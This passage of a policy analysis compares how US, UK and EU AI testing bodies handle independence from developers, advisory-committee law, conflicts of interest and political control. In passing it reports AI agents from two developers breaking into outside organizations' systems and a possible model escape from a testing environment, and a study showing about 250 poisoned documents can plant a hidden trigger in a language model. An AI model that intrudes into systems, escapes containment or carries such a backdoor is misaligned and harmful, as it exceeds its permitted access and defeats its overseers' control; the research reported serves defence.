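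On May 29, 2026, NIST gave the consortium its present name and a wider purpose. NIST said the group would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of AI developed in the United States. In 2023, the list of expertise NIST wanted from members included AI safety, fairness and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). By October 2026, NIST had dropped all three and added security vulnerabilities. An agency that promotes an industry's products has some reason to prefer tests that those products pass, though there is no evidence that NIST has weakened a test to help American companies.

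Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory do research with an outside party without buying anything from it. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the laboratory and its partners may all contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partners may contribute money. The law protects the trade secrets that partners bring to the work and lets the laboratory withhold some commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

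NIST gives its CRADA template to qualifying applicants, and its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* publicly describe some of the terms. Only organizations may join, and each must name everyone who will contribute, including people who help informally and never meet with NIST or another member. NIST screens applicants and selects from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis.

Under the consortium's terms, NIST does not evaluate commercial products there, which keeps the research precompetitive. The 2023 notice did envisage assessing "test systems and prototypes," so members can try out their methods on these, but no company should receive a government test result to advertise.

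Methods and products are harder to keep separate for AI than for drugs. An AI developer that helps write an evaluation can train its model on similar questions, whereas a drug company has no comparable way to prepare a drug for a kidney test. The model's score could then rise without any change in the danger the evaluation was meant to measure. A consortium can reduce this risk by agreeing openly on a method while leaving the questions to people outside the member companies.

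### What members may say in public

The amended CRADA gives members a short paragraph they may use to describe the consortium. It states that the member is collaborating with NIST on the science of measuring AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse anything used there, and where to find the official notices. NIST tells members not to go beyond that wording and says it will take "appropriate action" if they do. Members may reshare social media posts about the work only if NIST published the originals. Members who plan an op-ed or similar piece must send NIST the draft for clearance.

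The FDA's drug center also forbids consortium organizers to imply that the agency endorses them. NIST's rule is much broader because it restricts criticism as well as advertising. If a university in one of the task groups believed that company members had weakened a testing method, it could complain to NIST, but complaining publicly without NIST's clearance might breach its agreement. A ban on claims of endorsement would have protected NIST's name without restricting criticism. The FAQs do not cover research papers, for which the agreement may have separate terms.

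The consortium's written commitments to openness have also weakened. In 2023 NIST promised that its work would be "open and transparent." NIST's current invitation to new members repeats most of that sentence but omits those words, and it makes the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, available only to members. By contrast, the FDA's drug center requires organizers to publish the proceedings of working groups.

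### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

CAISI's testing agreements cover particular companies' models, which the consortium excludes. The center announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In early May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that the agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them afterward and do related research. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

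The companies take part voluntarily, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (the center's name at the time). The public knows little about the terms of their agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of the three newest from its website in May without explanation.

CAISI described one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements." Its staff may therefore help a developer fix a model and later assess whether the fix worked, much as FDA scientists helped Biogen analyze its Alzheimer's trials before reviewing the drug. The stakes differ because CAISI does not approve models, but its judgment is the main thing it offers. A tester who suggested a safeguard may be slow to conclude that it failed.

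Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, are all members of the consortium. Their employees can help develop methods that the center might later use to test their models. The FDA's drug center deals with a similar overlap by limiting what its liaisons may say and letting managers remove them from related reviews. NIST does not appear to have published similar rules, so it is unclear whether a government scientist who has spent a year in a task group may then run the finished test on a member's model.

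Fully separating the two jobs would be difficult for a small center, but partly separating them would be fairly easy. If a scientist had worked closely with one developer's staff, CAISI could keep that scientist off the final report on the developer's model and still let them work on the other four companies.

### Whether the consortium is an advisory committee

FACA did not apply to the 1989 food safety panel because the FDA neither formed nor managed it. NIST did form its consortium, and wrote in its 2023 notice that it "is establishing" the group, using the same verb as the statute. Whether FACA applies therefore depends on whether NIST formed the consortium to obtain advice or recommendations.

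NIST's best argument that FACA does not apply is that it wanted research. CRADA members supply data, models and labor, and they build things with government scientists. Shared datasets and testing software are not recommendations. The 2023 notice cites the CRADA law as part of its legal authority and does not mention FACA. The NIST (2026) notice that relaunched the consortium also describes its purpose as collaborative research. The argument is reasonable for much of the work, but signing a CRADA does not settle whether FACA applies. The CRADA law lets laboratories withhold some results from Freedom of Information Act requests, but it contains no exemption from FACA.

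NIST's 2023 notice describing the work also suggests that the consortium advises the agency. Under the notice, the consortium was responsible for developing guidelines, including guidance on identifying AI capabilities that could cause harm. NIST also hoped to use the consortium's resources to meet its obligations under President Biden's executive order on AI. If outside organizations meet regularly and agree on what a federal agency's guidance should contain, they are advising the agency, even if they also do experiments.

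The relaunched consortium's six task groups differ in how closely their work resembles advice. The last column applies FACA's definition to NIST's descriptions; no court has ruled on any of the groups.

| Task group | Planned work | Likelihood that FACA applies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing "zero drafts" | Early drafts of standards, which go to private standards organizations | Low, unless NIST also uses the drafts itself |
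| Annotation for AI risks | A tool kit for NIST's program on assessing AI's risks and effects | Low if members build the tools, higher if they tell NIST how to run the program |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranking of gaps and open problems in the science of evaluation | High if NIST uses the ranking to choose its own projects |
| BENGAL | Research with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on the flaws of language models | Low, because the work is mainly research |
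| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models and tests | Moderate if NIST issues the templates as federal guidance |
| Chemical and biological security | An exchange of approaches to testing | Low, because FACA does not cover exchanges of information |

The evaluation methods group's work is the hardest to defend as research. Its job is to "identify and prioritize gaps" using input from different kinds of organizations, and a joint list of priorities is close to a recommendation in the ordinary sense. NIST could avoid the problem by collecting each organization's list separately and ranking the gaps itself, since FACA does not cover individual advice.

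The zero drafts are a harder case. NIST describes them as preliminary drafts of standards, "as thorough as possible," that will enter a standards process led by the private sector. By that description, the members are writing for industry with the government's help, and federal rules exclude meetings of that kind from FACA. The White House budget office reasoned similarly in Circular A-119, its 1998 guidance on standards, that people who write standards are not ordinarily advising the government.

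But the government can use a draft for more than one purpose. Suppose the task group agrees that developers need to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge only once, before release. If NIST passes the draft to a standards organization and does nothing else with it, FACA probably does not apply. If CAISI reads the same draft and stops testing models after release, the companies have in effect recommended a change in federal practice. A court would have to decide whether NIST had wanted the draft partly for its own use, and records of the group's discussions would be the best evidence.

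A standards organization is only a partial safeguard. Its members can revise a draft from NIST, but a thorough draft is likely to determine what they debate. People who join only at that stage will have had no part in choosing what to measure.

FACA would also require fairly balanced membership. The consortium is broad, and open admission is fairer than letting a few companies choose the other members. But selecting applicants in the order they apply does not balance each task group. A small consumer organization may struggle to follow even one of the six groups, while a large developer can probably spare staff for all of them.

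NIST will have more discretion over any separate groups on national security research. It alone will decide who may join them, and extra security requirements will apply, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the relaunch notice. Such groups have good reason to meet in private, but if one of them advised the government, FACA would generally require officials to justify closing its meetings. The act lets the director of national intelligence exempt committees that serve the director's office when compliance would endanger national security. That exemption might cover a committee formed by IARPA, which is part of the office, but wouldn't automatically extend to a NIST committee that worked with IARPA.

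If the whole consortium were treated as an advisory committee, companies would be less willing to discuss unreleased models, and public meetings about biological weapons tests could help people who would misuse the information. NIST could instead keep the laboratory work under CRADAs and send any joint recommendations to a formal committee, such as its long-standing Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The public would then see the advice but not the confidential data behind it.

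The testing agreements raise fewer problems under FACA. One developer's employees are not a committee when they discuss their company's own model with CAISSI. They would become part of one if CAISSI regularly brought all five companies together and asked them to agree on how it should test.

### Conflicts of interest and partners' money

The criminal law on financial conflicts, 18 U.S.C. § 208, applies to NIST's employees as it does to the FDA's. The CRADA law also requires any agency that uses CRADAs to review its standards of conduct and make sure they address the conflicts these agreements are likely to create, such as a former employee negotiating with the agency on behalf of a new employer. If existing law is inadequate, the agency must propose changes to Congress. The CRADA law's requirements are useful, but they do not forbid any particular investment, job or payment.

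The same law lets a laboratory accept funds from a CRADA partner, keep them and use them to hire people for the joint work. A developer that could not lawfully add to a NIST scientist's salary could therefore help pay for the research program that employs the scientist. In its descriptions of the consortium, NIST asks for expertise, products, data, models and help with facilities, but not cash. If partners did contribute money, the CRADA law would not require NIST to separate payers from reviewers, even though independence seems to call for it.

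Partners can also lend staff to the center. NIST lists guest researcher arrangements, alongside federal jobs, among the ways to work with it. Section 208 covers government officials, so a visitor who is still paid by an outside employer may not be covered. That employer has an interest in what the center learns about competitors, and the simplest protection is to deny visitors access to other companies' confidential files.

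The Commerce Department appears to have no equivalent of the FDA's ban on employees owning shares in significantly regulated companies. A CAISI scientist may own shares in an AI developer and stay out of matters that affect it. Government-wide rules also exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares when a matter involves specific parties, so a scientist with $12,000 of Microsoft shares could normally help evaluate a Microsoft model. A scientist with $20,000 would need to sell some shares, obtain a waiver or stand aside.

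An investment ban would be easy to apply at CAISI because so few companies have testing agreements. The FDA's definition would work badly there because it covers companies that get at least 10% of their sales from regulated products. A very large technology company could make the most important AI models and still get less than 10% of its sales from them. A ban that named each company with a testing agreement, and its parent, would avoid this problem.

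### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the center, but the administration reversed the choice within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and that people attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from the Commerce Department, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else. ABC News describes him as hired and then fired.

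Anthropic had refused a Pentagon request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security." The government was in a dispute with one of the five developers whose models CAISI tests.

Burns's background raised a real conflict-of-interest problem. The federal impartiality rule treats an official's employer from the past year as a close connection. Burns should therefore have stayed out of evaluations of Anthropic's models for a time if a reasonable person would have doubted the director's impartiality, unless the department gave permission. A deputy could have handled those evaluations. Recusal would have been awkward for the head of a small center, but conflict rules are designed for this situation.

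Shares would have been a more serious obstacle. The Commerce Department's explanation to Mitchell does not mention whether Burns held any in Anthropic or OpenAI. If Burns did, section 208 would have applied however small the holding, because the exemption for small investments does not cover private companies and both were private at the time. A director with Anthropic shares might also have had to stand aside from reports on rival companies' models, since a damaging report can lead customers to choose Anthropic instead. Because there were only a few leading developers, this could have left the director with little to supervise. Selling the shares would have been the obvious remedy, although private shares often come with limits on who may buy them and when.

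The removal does not look like an application of these rules. The department thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that it had decided to go in another direction. A conflict rule would treat a recent employee of Google or xAI the same as one from Anthropic, and officials would normally consider recusal or a sale before replacing the person. An administration may still defensibly prefer a director with no recent ties to a company the center tests, if it applies that policy to every company. As it was, other experts could reasonably conclude that the problem was which company Burns had worked for.

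The replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director of the center, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Raman, who had led NIST only since June 30, still held both jobs in early November, so the same person is currently responsible for the consortium and for the center that tests some of its members.

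### The budget and the missing reports

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A small budget can reduce a tester's independence as well as its capacity, because a tester that cannot afford to develop its own methods or hire enough specialists has to rely more on developers for both.

The center's influence depends heavily on its publications, which the administration restricted in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd urged two White House officials to let the center resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing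 Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Budd's letter shows that a member of the president's party took the Journal's report seriously and thought the pause was a mistake. The letter cites that report, which relied on unnamed sources, so it is not independent confirmation.

The pause was either partial or fairly short. NIST's website lists later assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (released in June) and GLM-5.3 (released in August), along with a joint exercise with the UK institute. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), made a narrower complaint, asking why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). These details are hard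 to reconcile with the claim that the center no longer publishes its research.

The missing reports matter because a center that reported only on foreign models could give a misleading picture of where the risks are, even if every report were accurate. Z.ai let the public download GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so CAISSI could test them without the company's cooperation, and a critical report would not embarrass an American developer. But CAISSI may see models from the five companies with agreements before anyone else outside the company that made them. If it cannot publish what it finds, the public has to rely mostly on the developer's account.

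### Political control and the case for it

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story ABC News carried in November. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. This evidence is limited, but the reported change is consistent with the earlier removal of a director and the pause in reports.

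Political control differs from regulatory capture in that elected leaders and their staff do the steering, and their interests may be those of the industry, one favored company or nobody in the industry. For example, if CAISI found a serious flaw in a model from a company on good terms with the president, officials might want to bury the report to protect that company. They might also want to bury a report that Anthropic's latest model was safer than its rivals, in order to punish Anthropic.

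The rules that protect the FDA from industry would do little to stop an official from shelving a report for political reasons. The official could do so without owning shares, accepting gifts or hoping for a job. FACA regulates advice from outsiders, not instructions from the White House to a Commerce Department employee. Completely separating CAISI's scientists from the developers would not reduce this risk either.

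The two risks can also combine. The critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials will soften the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. A developer that fails to persuade a scientist can complain to the White House, where officials may know less about the evidence but have more power over what the center publishes.

Companies can also lobby on the center's behalf. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may think that credible government testing is good for everyone, including OpenAI. A company may also prefer one federal tester that it knows well to many unfamiliar ones. Whatever the motive, the center would have another dependence to manage if it owed part of its budget to lobbying by a company it tests.

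There is a serious case for closer ties to the White House. Supporters told the Associated Press that such ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The center cannot stop a release, so its findings matter only if someone with power pays attention. If its staff found that a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, the White House could warn other agencies and press the developer within hours, while a NIST scientist might spend that time finding the right person to contact. Elected officials are also answerable for national security decisions in a way that a testing center is not.

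These are good reasons to inform the White House early, but weaker reasons to let it decide what the public may learn. The same story describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, analyzes the results and shares them with the public. That agency also answers to the president, which suggests that political supervision and regular publication can coexist. If CAISI had to publish each evaluation by a deadline, and explain in writing when security required an exception, officials could still act on a finding but would have a harder time hiding it.

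Making the center a fully independent agency would probably be harder than it once was. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove members of independent commissions. The group therefore looks partly outside the government for independence.

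### Self-regulation by the developers

The White House is considering a larger role for the companies themselves. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will carry out the agreement with six developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

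Such an organization could draw on more expertise than CAISSI can afford and act faster than Congress. But it would fall outside several limits on joint work between government and industry. If the companies formed and ran it, FACA would not apply to its advice. If Clayton's office controlled it, FACA might apply, but Clayton could exempt it on national security grounds. Federal conflict-of-interest laws would bind officials who took part but not the company employees who wrote the standards.

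Finance has long used this model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by brokers, writes and enforces rules for them. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body with only the intelligence director's permission would have no comparable supervisor. Developers would set the standards for their own products, and a government official who disagreed would have to persuade them or withdraw support from the whole arrangement.

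### A clearinghouse and developers' fees

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a stronger separation. It argues that claims about the safety of AI systems now rest on tests by the developer or by evaluators the developer has chosen. Under its proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers would pay into a common fund that supports the auditors, including new firms.

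Having the clearinghouse assign evaluators is the most valuable part of the plan. An evaluator who needs a developer's next contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer, even if nobody mentions the contract. If the clearinghouse chooses the evaluator and pays from pooled money, the evaluator has much less to lose from a harsh report. Drug user fees work similarly because the FDA keeps the application fee even when it rejects the drug.

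The weakness is that the fees would be optional. Drug companies generally have to pay the FDA before they can sell a new drug, but an AI developer that disliked the clearinghouse's auditors could stop paying and still release its model, unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to stay.

The small number of leading developers makes this worse. If five companies split the cost of a $10 million testing program equally, one departure would remove a fifth of the budget and could force the testing body to dismiss staff. A single drug company, by contrast, has little power over the FDA's finances. The FDA collected 2,781 program fees from drug companies in 2025, so a company with 50 approved products paid less than 2% of the total.

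A mandatory charge would remove the threat of leaving. New York's RAISE Act may provide an example. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers, and after amendments in 2026 it appears to let the state recover the office's costs from those developers. The department already charges banks and insurers for supervising them.

Developers would still have an interest in how much the office spent and on what. They could lobby the legislature, but they would not automatically get to negotiate privately every five years over the work their fees will fund, as drug companies do with the FDA. To keep it that way, a legislature could set the charge by formula and let the office choose the tests.

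## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office both work closely with the leading AI developers. The Institute tests models but cannot order a company to do anything. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act and can fine a developer or order it to take a model off the market. Both bodies also advise companies on making their models safer, and later judge those companies' work. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers neither body because it applies only to US agencies.

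### The UK institute's place in government

The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million from the government. No act of Parliament created it, and it is part of a government department, not a separate legal body, so ministers can redirect or close it without asking Parliament. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 2026, when the government split that department's work among three others, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

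ABC News' comparison with the US center implies that the institute receives about $80 million a year. The money comes from taxpayers, so the institute does not negotiate fees with industry the way the FDA does with drug companies.

The institute has been close to the officials who promote AI. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, was appointed to a senior government post in August 2025. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists his two responsibilities as "AI opportunities" and the institute. In the same month, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These ties let the institute take its findings directly to people with power, but officials who have promised economic growth from AI may not welcome a report that a popular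 model is dangerous.

### Agreements and joint research with developers

The institute sees unreleased models because companies let it. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government's 2023 announcement of the institute's first chair, reported that AI companies had committed to give the institute "early or priority access" to models. The commitment was voluntary, and the institute has no legal power to enforce it.

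Some of the work is precompetitive joint research. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for data science and AI, published a study of how an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a language model by adding malicious documents to its training data. About 250 documents were enough, even for a model more than 20 times larger than the smallest one tested. That December, Google DeepMind agreed to share models and data with the institute for joint studies, including on monitoring how models reason.

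Companies also help pay for research that the institute organizes. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers working on how to keep advanced AI under control, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Because the grants go to outsiders, this is less of a worry than if the companies paid the institute's testers. But it gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and the backers would have an interest in which problems get priority.

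The government may also become a customer. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release giving the institute its present name in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with the institute and looked forward to exploring how Claude, the company's AI assistant, could improve public services. If a department builds a service on Claude and the institute then finds a serious flaw in it, the finding will embarrass the government as well as Anthropic.

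### What binds the institute's staff and advisers

Institute employees are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. They may not use official information for private gain or accept gifts that might reasonably seem to compromise their judgment. Under the government's separate management code, they must declare any business interests, including shares, that they could use their position to advance, and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them.

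Breaking these rules is normally a disciplinary matter, whereas a US official who violates section 208 commits a crime. The general British rules also have no list like the FDA's of shares that officials may not own, so much depends on the judgment of the manager who reads the declaration.

Under the Business Appointment Rules, senior officials must get approval for a new post for up to two years after leaving government. Junior staff generally need approval for a shorter period, and only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt officially with the new employer. The government can impose a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby former colleagues, but the rules are hard to enforce once somebody has left. They probably matter more to the institute than the rules on gifts, because the companies it tests are among the employers that most need its specialists' skills.

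A 2026 dispute over another public body showed that such safeguards may inspire little confidence. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science. He joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and planned to remain ARIA's chair. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, an agency spokesperson said the responsible department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed to "robust mitigations," including that Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise.

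The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected in a letter that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest." Clifford resigned from ARIA on September 7 (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Officials had thought recusal was enough for a public chair paid by an AI developer. Recusal might have worked, but ARIA funds so much AI research that its chair would have had to step aside often.

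Outside experts may come under a different code, the Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils, which is guidance rather than law. Under it, committees that advise the government on science should keep a public register of members' interests and publish their agendas, minutes and advice. The code could cover a standing panel that told the institute which dangers to test for, but it does not fit a project in which the institute's scientists and a developer's employees run experiments together.

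### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, was a technology investor with shares in companies whose work it would examine. When the government announced the appointment in June 2023, it said only that Hogarth had agreed to several measures, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell directly within the body's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold a stake in Faculty, an AI company that officials had judged out of scope. He apparently kept the Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

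The sale terms were unusually strict. Hogarth received the June 2023 price for his shares, whatever they were worth when the sale went through. If an official's stake in a developer was worth £1 million on the day of the appointment and £3 million when it was sold, the official would get £1 million. The official could therefore gain nothing by helping the company from the first day, even if the sale took many months. Ordinary divestment leaves an official with an interest in the share price until the sale is complete.

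The fixed price also means that the buyer receives the increase in value, which is £2 million in the example, so it would matter if the buyer were a friend or business partner. The department's disclosure does not name the buyers of Hogarth's shares or give the dates and amounts of the sales.

Hogarth also promised not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. As worded, the procurement promise did not cover choosing which models to test or what to publish about them. The sales resolved most of that problem for his personal shares.

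They did not cover Plural, the venture capital fund where Hogarth remained a general partner throughout. He agreed to stay out of the fund's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. In US law, Section 208 treats a general partner's interests as the official's own, so an American official in that position would probably have had to stay out of government matters affecting those companies, unless the agency granted a waiver. The British arrangement kept inside knowledge from guiding the fund's trades but did less to prevent the fund's interests from influencing the institute.

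The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the list on October 18, 2024, and last updated it in February 2025. For the 16 months between the appointment and first publication, the public had to trust that the sales were happening. The last term listed for Hogarth as chair ended in December 2025.

The UK government set different terms for Hogarth and another AI adviser. A senior official would decide whether the other adviser could keep any increase in value, and that adviser had to stay out of all public procurement, a wider ban than Hogarth's. Both sets of terms were negotiated individually, and a general rule would be easier for outsiders to check.

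### The EU AI Office's powers and their start dates

The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks," the Act's term for large-scale dangers from such models. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) explained that the duties and the power to enforce them began at different times.

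| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | The duties begin to apply. |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office can enforce them for new models. |
| August 2, 2027 | The AI Office can enforce them for models that were already on the market in August 2025. |

A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement against general-purpose models began on time.

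The EU AI Office can request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Unlike the FDA, the office does not approve products before they go on sale.

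The EU AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) that the requests went to dozens of companies. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

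OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during the summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes a testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarized the Euronews report, said that the two developers had volunteered documents but the office had found them insufficient. This is some evidence that the office was still willing to press the companies after a year of cooperation.

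### Helping the companies it supervises

In the year before its powers began, the EU AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Companies gave it information, and it worked with them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the office will continue them after August 2026, using its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office, described its approach during that year as "very cooperative."

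The dialogues concern a company's own practices, so they are closer to the FDA's meetings with Biogen about aducanumab than to a liaison's work with a consortium.

The AI Office also works with developers as a group, through a code of practice published on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it to show compliance with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories formed to apply the code consistently.

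At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, the office explained how developers could study a model's use after release to find risks they had missed. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer might go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor had released a potentially unsafe one. The office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. On August 2, the office gained the power to penalize companies that failed to do so.

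There are good reasons for this. The law is new, the methods for testing advanced models change every few months, and a developer that misunderstands its duties could release a dangerous model before anyone has time to fine it. Talking to companies together is also fairer than advising each one privately, although developers that have not signed miss the discussion.

### Rules for the office's staff and outside experts

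The EU's staff regulations, which cover AI Office officials, forbid staff from dealing with a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, former officials must tell their institution about a new job, and it can forbid the job or attach conditions. In a case that did not involve the AI Office, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, examined how the Commission applied these rules to a manager who had spent more than 20 years in its competition department and then joined a multinational company to handle competition matters. The Ombudsman found no maladministration.

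The AI Act sets stricter terms for the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts that supports the office. Members must be independent of every AI developer and publish a declaration of their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest. The panel is the closest the office has to a group of reviewers who have not been advising the companies. It can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models.

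For other advisory groups, the closest counterpart to FACA is a decision the Commission adopted in 2016 on its expert groups.

| | FACA | The Commission's expert group rules |
|---|---|---|
| Groups covered | Those that an agency "established or utilized" for advice, with at least one outside member | Those that the Commission sets up for advice |
| Balance | Required | Required as far as possible |
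| Meetings | Open unless officials justify closing them | Normally closed |
| Records | Detailed minutes | Agendas and minutes in a public register |
| Members' interests | Conflict-of-interest law applies to members who serve as government employees | Members appointed in a personal capacity publish declarations |
| Enforcement | Courts | Mainly complaints to the Commission or the Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding |

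The Signatory Taskforce may fall outside these rules because, by the Commission's account, the companies established it. Under FACA, a US court would also consider whether the agency managed the group, and an agency that chairs the meetings is at least close to managing it. The office could still argue that it mostly gives advice at these meetings and seldom receives any. The Commission publishes the taskforce's members and rules of procedure, but rights groups and small publishers have no seat on it.

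### Complaints about the code of practice

In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code, with comments from many companies, researchers and campaign groups. Complaints about industry influence started while the experts were still writing. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, argued that developers had far better access than everyone else.

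By one account, the Commission approved nearly 400 organizations to take part in the drafting. Developers could attend special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, and US companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organizations could not attend and did not receive the minutes, despite a promise to share them. In the larger meetings, they typed questions into an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said they were told then to expect only minor changes.

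The investigation's strongest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must address to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated their lobbying, but there is weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the change, because the drafters may have had other reasons. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources were anonymous participants who were unhappy with the process.

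Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels." If the account of the workshops is accurate, this reply is hard to accept. The Commission could have made a better defense by arguing that the drafters needed technical facts that only developers had. That would justify separate workshops, but not withholding the minutes from the other participants. Congress requires the FDA to publish minutes of its fee talks with drug companies for much the same reason.

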